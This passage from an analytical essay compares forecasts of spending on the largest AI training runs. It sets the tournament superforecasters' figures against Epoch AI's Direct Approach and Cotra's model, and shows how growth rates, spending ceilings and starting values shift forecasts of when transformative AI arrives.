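| Quantity measured | Cluster cost of $3 billion, ceiling raised in proportion | $220 billion | $2 trillion | 30% |
| Quantity measured | Cluster cost of $3 billion, ceiling unchanged | $140 billion | $328 billion | 21% |
| Past runs counted | Early growth of 1.6 times a year | $5 billion | $328 billion | 30% |
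| Past runs counted | Early growth of 3.5 times a year | $140 billion | $328 billion | 30% |
| Starting value | $35 million | $3 billion | $328 billion | 44% |
| Starting value | $1 billion | $66 billion | $328 billion | 26% |
| Ceiling | 0.0137% of world output | $17 billion | $32 billion | 18% |
| Ceiling | 1.46% of world output | $39 billion | $3.4 trillion | 42% |
| Feedback from AI | World output grows 10% a year from 2030 | $35 billion | $1.3 trillion | 37% |
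| Feedback from AI | World output grows 20% a year from 2030 | $35 billion | $7.6 trillion | 47% |

The spending projections for 2030 and 2050 depend mostly on different inputs. The choice of past training runs changes projected spending in 2030 by a factor of 28 but has no effect on the 2050 figure. The ceiling changes projected spending by a factor of about two in 2030 and more than 100 in 2050.

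This pattern holds only if the baseline's ceiling is low enough for spending to reach. If early growth is below about 36% a year, spending does not come within 5% of the ceiling by 2050, so the growth rate affects the final sum. The tournament's rates are well below that threshold, while even the slowest measured trend for large runs, 60% a year, is well above it.

### The quantity measured and the runs counted

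Measuring the cost of clusters instead of training runs multiplies every dollar figure by about six but doesn't change the growth rate. If a forecaster converts the current spending figure but forgets to convert the ceiling, projected growth falls to an average of 21% a year, even though the forecaster's beliefs about AI haven't changed.

Broader measures also have less room to grow. The capital expenditure of the five companies that Wachter and Wachter studied was already about 0.3% of world output in 2025, while Grok 4's final run cost 0.0004%. If capital expenditure grew 6% a year and the cost of the largest run caught up with it by 2050, the cost of the run would have to grow 38% a year. A forecast of 6% for one and a forecast of 38% for the other could therefore both be right. (A single run will probably never absorb that much of the companies' investment, but it could take a much larger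 share than it does now.)

Projected growth at the company level lies in between. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally expects its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. This is close to the measured growth of training costs, but a company can expand that fast by serving more customers, without making its largest training run bigger.

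The projected growth rates differ partly because they are based on different sets of training runs. Epoch AI's 2023 study of unusually large runs gives growth of 1.6 times a year, the top-ten models since 2016 give 2.4, and Epoch AI's current dashboard gives 3.5. In the baseline, spending comes within 5% of the ceiling in 2041 at the lowest rate, 2034 at the middle rate and 2031 at the highest. The choice of rate mainly affects when spending nears the ceiling, which is why it matters so much for forecasts of transformative AI.

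### Averages over different periods

The baseline path also shows that one forecast can give very different growth rates depending on the years averaged, so a long-run average is not directly comparable with a recent trend. Spending on this path grows by an average of 135% a year from 2025 to 2030, 52% a year from 2025 to 2040, and 30% a year from 2025 to 2050. From 2035 to 2050, it grows by less than 3% a year.

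The 8.6% a year from the tournament is an average over 26 years. By itself, it is compatible with a boom in which spending could double every year from $35 million in 2024 to $280 million in 2027, then barely change until 2050. Only the separate forecast for 2030, about $100 million, shows that the median superforecaster did not expect this.

In an online discussion, one reader of Hadshar's work applied the long-run average growth rate to the near term. He combined the superforecasters' 95th percentile of $70 million with the doubling time of more than six years, and concluded that even the most aggressive forecasters expected only $140 million by 2032. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million. That implies growth of 24% a year until 2030 and about 7% a year afterwards, so the 26-year average of 11% does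 not match either period. The reader still thought $250 million was far too low, which was reasonable because Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

Hadshar's comparison with the Direct Approach has a milder version of the same problem. It compares the superforecasters' 6.4–11% with Epoch AI's original 34–91%, which is growth before the ceiling takes effect. With the median ceiling, initial growth of 34% averages out to 33% through 2050, and initial growth of 91% averages out to 37%. A fair comparison would use 33–37%. The gap is still large, but the upper ends then differ by a factor of about three instead of eight.

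### Starting values and the tournament's path

If the starting value is too low, average growth looks faster in forecasts where a ceiling sets the final sum, because spending has further to climb. Many forecasters in the tournament instead multiplied the current cost by a modest factor, so starting too low would leave their growth rates unchanged but lower every later sum.

The tournament's forecast has now failed in this second way. Grok 4's training run took place in 2025, but the superforecasters' median path, which starts at $35 million and grows 8.6% a year, doesn't reach its cost until 2056. Even the path through their 95th percentiles doesn't reach it until around 2043.

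Putting the actual cost into the path leaves two ways to read the forecast:

- If the 2050 level of $300 million still holds, the cost of the largest run has to fall by 1.9% a year for 25 years.
- If the growth rate of 8.6% still holds, the largest run of 2050 costs $3.9 billion, 13 times what the median superforecaster predicted.

The 8.6% annual growth rate is calculated from the forecasters' spending estimates for 2024 and 2050. Actual spending has already passed both estimates, so the rate no longer describes its path. Someone could still argue that spending will grow 8.6% a year from today's level, but that would be a new forecast and would need its own justification.

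The starting value also explains part of the gap between the tournament and the other forecasts. Cotra's path is about 1,800 times as high as the superforecasters' in 2050. It was already 26 times as high in 2025, and faster growth accounts for the remaining factor of 70. In orders of magnitude, her higher starting value accounts for over two-fifths of the gap. The 2050 sums of the superforecasters and the Direct Approach differ by a factor of 1,100. On the same scale, the starting value accounts for only about a fifth of that gap, and the difference in growth accounts for the rest.

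### The ceiling and feedback from AI

Cotra and Epoch AI set their ceilings in different ways but reach similar results. By 2050, Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP is only 1.7 times Epoch AI's ceiling of 0.14% of world output. Using Cotra's ceiling in the baseline raises average growth from 30% to 32% a year. Much more uncertainty comes from Epoch AI's own range of ceilings, which gives average growth of 18% a year at the low end and 42% at the high end.

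Cotra's model and the Direct Approach leave out feedback from AI, in which AI makes the economy richer and the richer economy spends more on AI. If world output grew 20% a year from 2030 and the ceiling on spending stayed at 0.14% of output, spending in 2050 would be 23 times the baseline. With growth that rapid, investors would probably also accept a higher share, which would raise spending further.

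Most people in the tournament gave such feedback little weight. In a survey at the tournament's end, the median superforecaster put the chance of TAI by 2070 at 3.75%, and the median expert put it at 16%, according to Hadshar. The survey defined TAI as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. Someone who thinks TAI is that unlikely has no reason to include it in a median forecast of spending.

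Feedback can raise either the starting level of spending or its growth rate, depending on how far ahead investors see it. In GATE, investors foresee the benefits and spend heavily from the first year, while in Wachter and Wachter's model, investment jumps with each boom.

### What the disagreement does to forecasts of transformative AI

Faster spending growth makes transformative AI affordable sooner in both Cotra's model and the Direct Approach. If spending grows 63% a year, the middle of Epoch AI's original range, a developer can buy 58 times as much compute after ten years as it could if spending grew 8.6% a year. At the slower rate, the developer has to wait for cheaper chips and better algorithms to make up the difference.

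Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the tournament's answers into both models, with these results:

| Model | Source of the inputs | Median date for TAI | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | Epoch AI, original inputs | 2036 | 70% | 80% |
| Direct Approach | Experts | 2052 | 49% | 74% |
| Direct Approach | Superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 66% |
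| Cotra's model | Cotra | 2050 | 46% | 78% |
| Cotra's model | Superforecasters, medians | About 2090 | 20% | 60% |
| Cotra's model | Superforecasters, most aggressive | About 2065 | 32% | 71% |
| Cotra's model | Superforecasters, most conservative | After 2100 | 7% | 31% |

Among the inputs the tournament asked about, spending growth was the largest single cause of the difference in both models. In the Direct Approach, slower algorithmic progress was a close second. In Cotra's model, the other main cause was the price of computing, which she expected to halve every 2.5 years and the superforecasters expected to halve every 4.1 years.

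The superforecasters expected the compute needed for a fixed task to halve every 1.6 years, slower than Epoch AI assumed but faster than Cotra's 2 to 3.5 years, so their forecast affected the two models in opposite ways. The tournament's question covered only one image-recognition test, where progress may be easier than on the tasks that matter for TAI. When Hadshar lengthened the halving time to 2.7 years to allow for this, the results of Cotra's model did not change significantly.

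Nobody forecast any of the tournament dates. With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of TAI by 2070 and Cotra's model gives 35%, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. Slow spending growth therefore explains only a small part of their scepticism. They probably also doubted that enough compute would produce TAI, or that TAI would make output grow so fast.

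The median of 2036 is also out of date. Epoch AI's page now gives 2029, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI had raised its assumptions about both algorithmic progress and spending, so the seven-year change does not measure the effect of spending alone.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of Cotra's error about TAI to algorithmic progress and gives the size of each error. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a later model, expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7, about three times as much. Algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year instead of the expected 1.3, which accounts for a factor of 2.3 in the total error. Spending, chip prices and the length of training runs together account for the remaining factor of 1.3.

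Slower spending also delays AI progress in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. The model assumes that only compute drives research, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. When they also include human researchers' contribution to better algorithms, growth in task length falls by about 45% instead of 50%, so the result depends little on that assumption, at least while people do the research.

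### Whether the compute requirement matters more

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 project, objected that such comparisons leave out the most important input, the amount of compute needed to train TAI, which the tournament never asked about. In his view, this input affects the result of Cotra's model far more than any other and is also the most subjective. When he replaced only her estimate of it with one he found reasonable, the median date became about 2030. A more extreme estimate in the other direction could push the forecast back indefinitely.

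Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more subjective than the other inputs and mattered more to the final result. But she replied that the other inputs were negligible only if one shared Kokotajlo's view of the requirement. If one accepted Cotra's requirement, the tournament's inputs still moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090.

A simple calculation supports both of them. The number of years until TAI is affordable is roughly the gap between today's compute and the requirement, in orders of magnitude (OOM), divided by the yearly growth of effective compute:

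| Growth in OOM per year | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Computing power per dollar | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Algorithms | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.30 |

If the gap is two orders of magnitude, it closes in about six years with Cotra's inputs and about seven with the superforecasters'. In that case, spending growth hardly matters, as Kokotajlo argued.

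Closing a gap of 8 orders of magnitude (OOM) in effective compute takes about 46 years under the superforecasters' forecast and 24 under the other forecast. The difference is this large because Cotra's model caps the total gain from algorithms at between 2 and 5 OOM, depending on the biological anchor. With a cap of 3 OOM, the superforecasters' fast algorithmic progress runs out after 16 years. Effective compute then grows only 0.11 OOM a year, so each further tenfold increase takes nine years. Slow spending growth therefore adds the most years when the compute requirement is high.

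The two inputs are also connected. Another participant in the discussion thought that the tournament's spending figures would noticeably delay even Kokotajlo's date, but added that forecasters who shared his low estimate of the requirement would probably have predicted more spending. That seems right, because a company would pay much more for a training run if it believed TAI was only a few years away. Few people on either side would have thought a low requirement and the tournament's spending path were likely to occur together.

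In the 2025 update that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on, John Crox tested the effects of newer growth rates and a lower compute requirement in Davidson's model, separately and together. With Davidson's original inputs, AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. Newer figures for the growth of compute and algorithms moved that date to late 2034. Keeping the old growth rates but lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP moved it to 2032, so the requirement had the larger effect, but by only about two years. Both changes together moved the date to late 2028.
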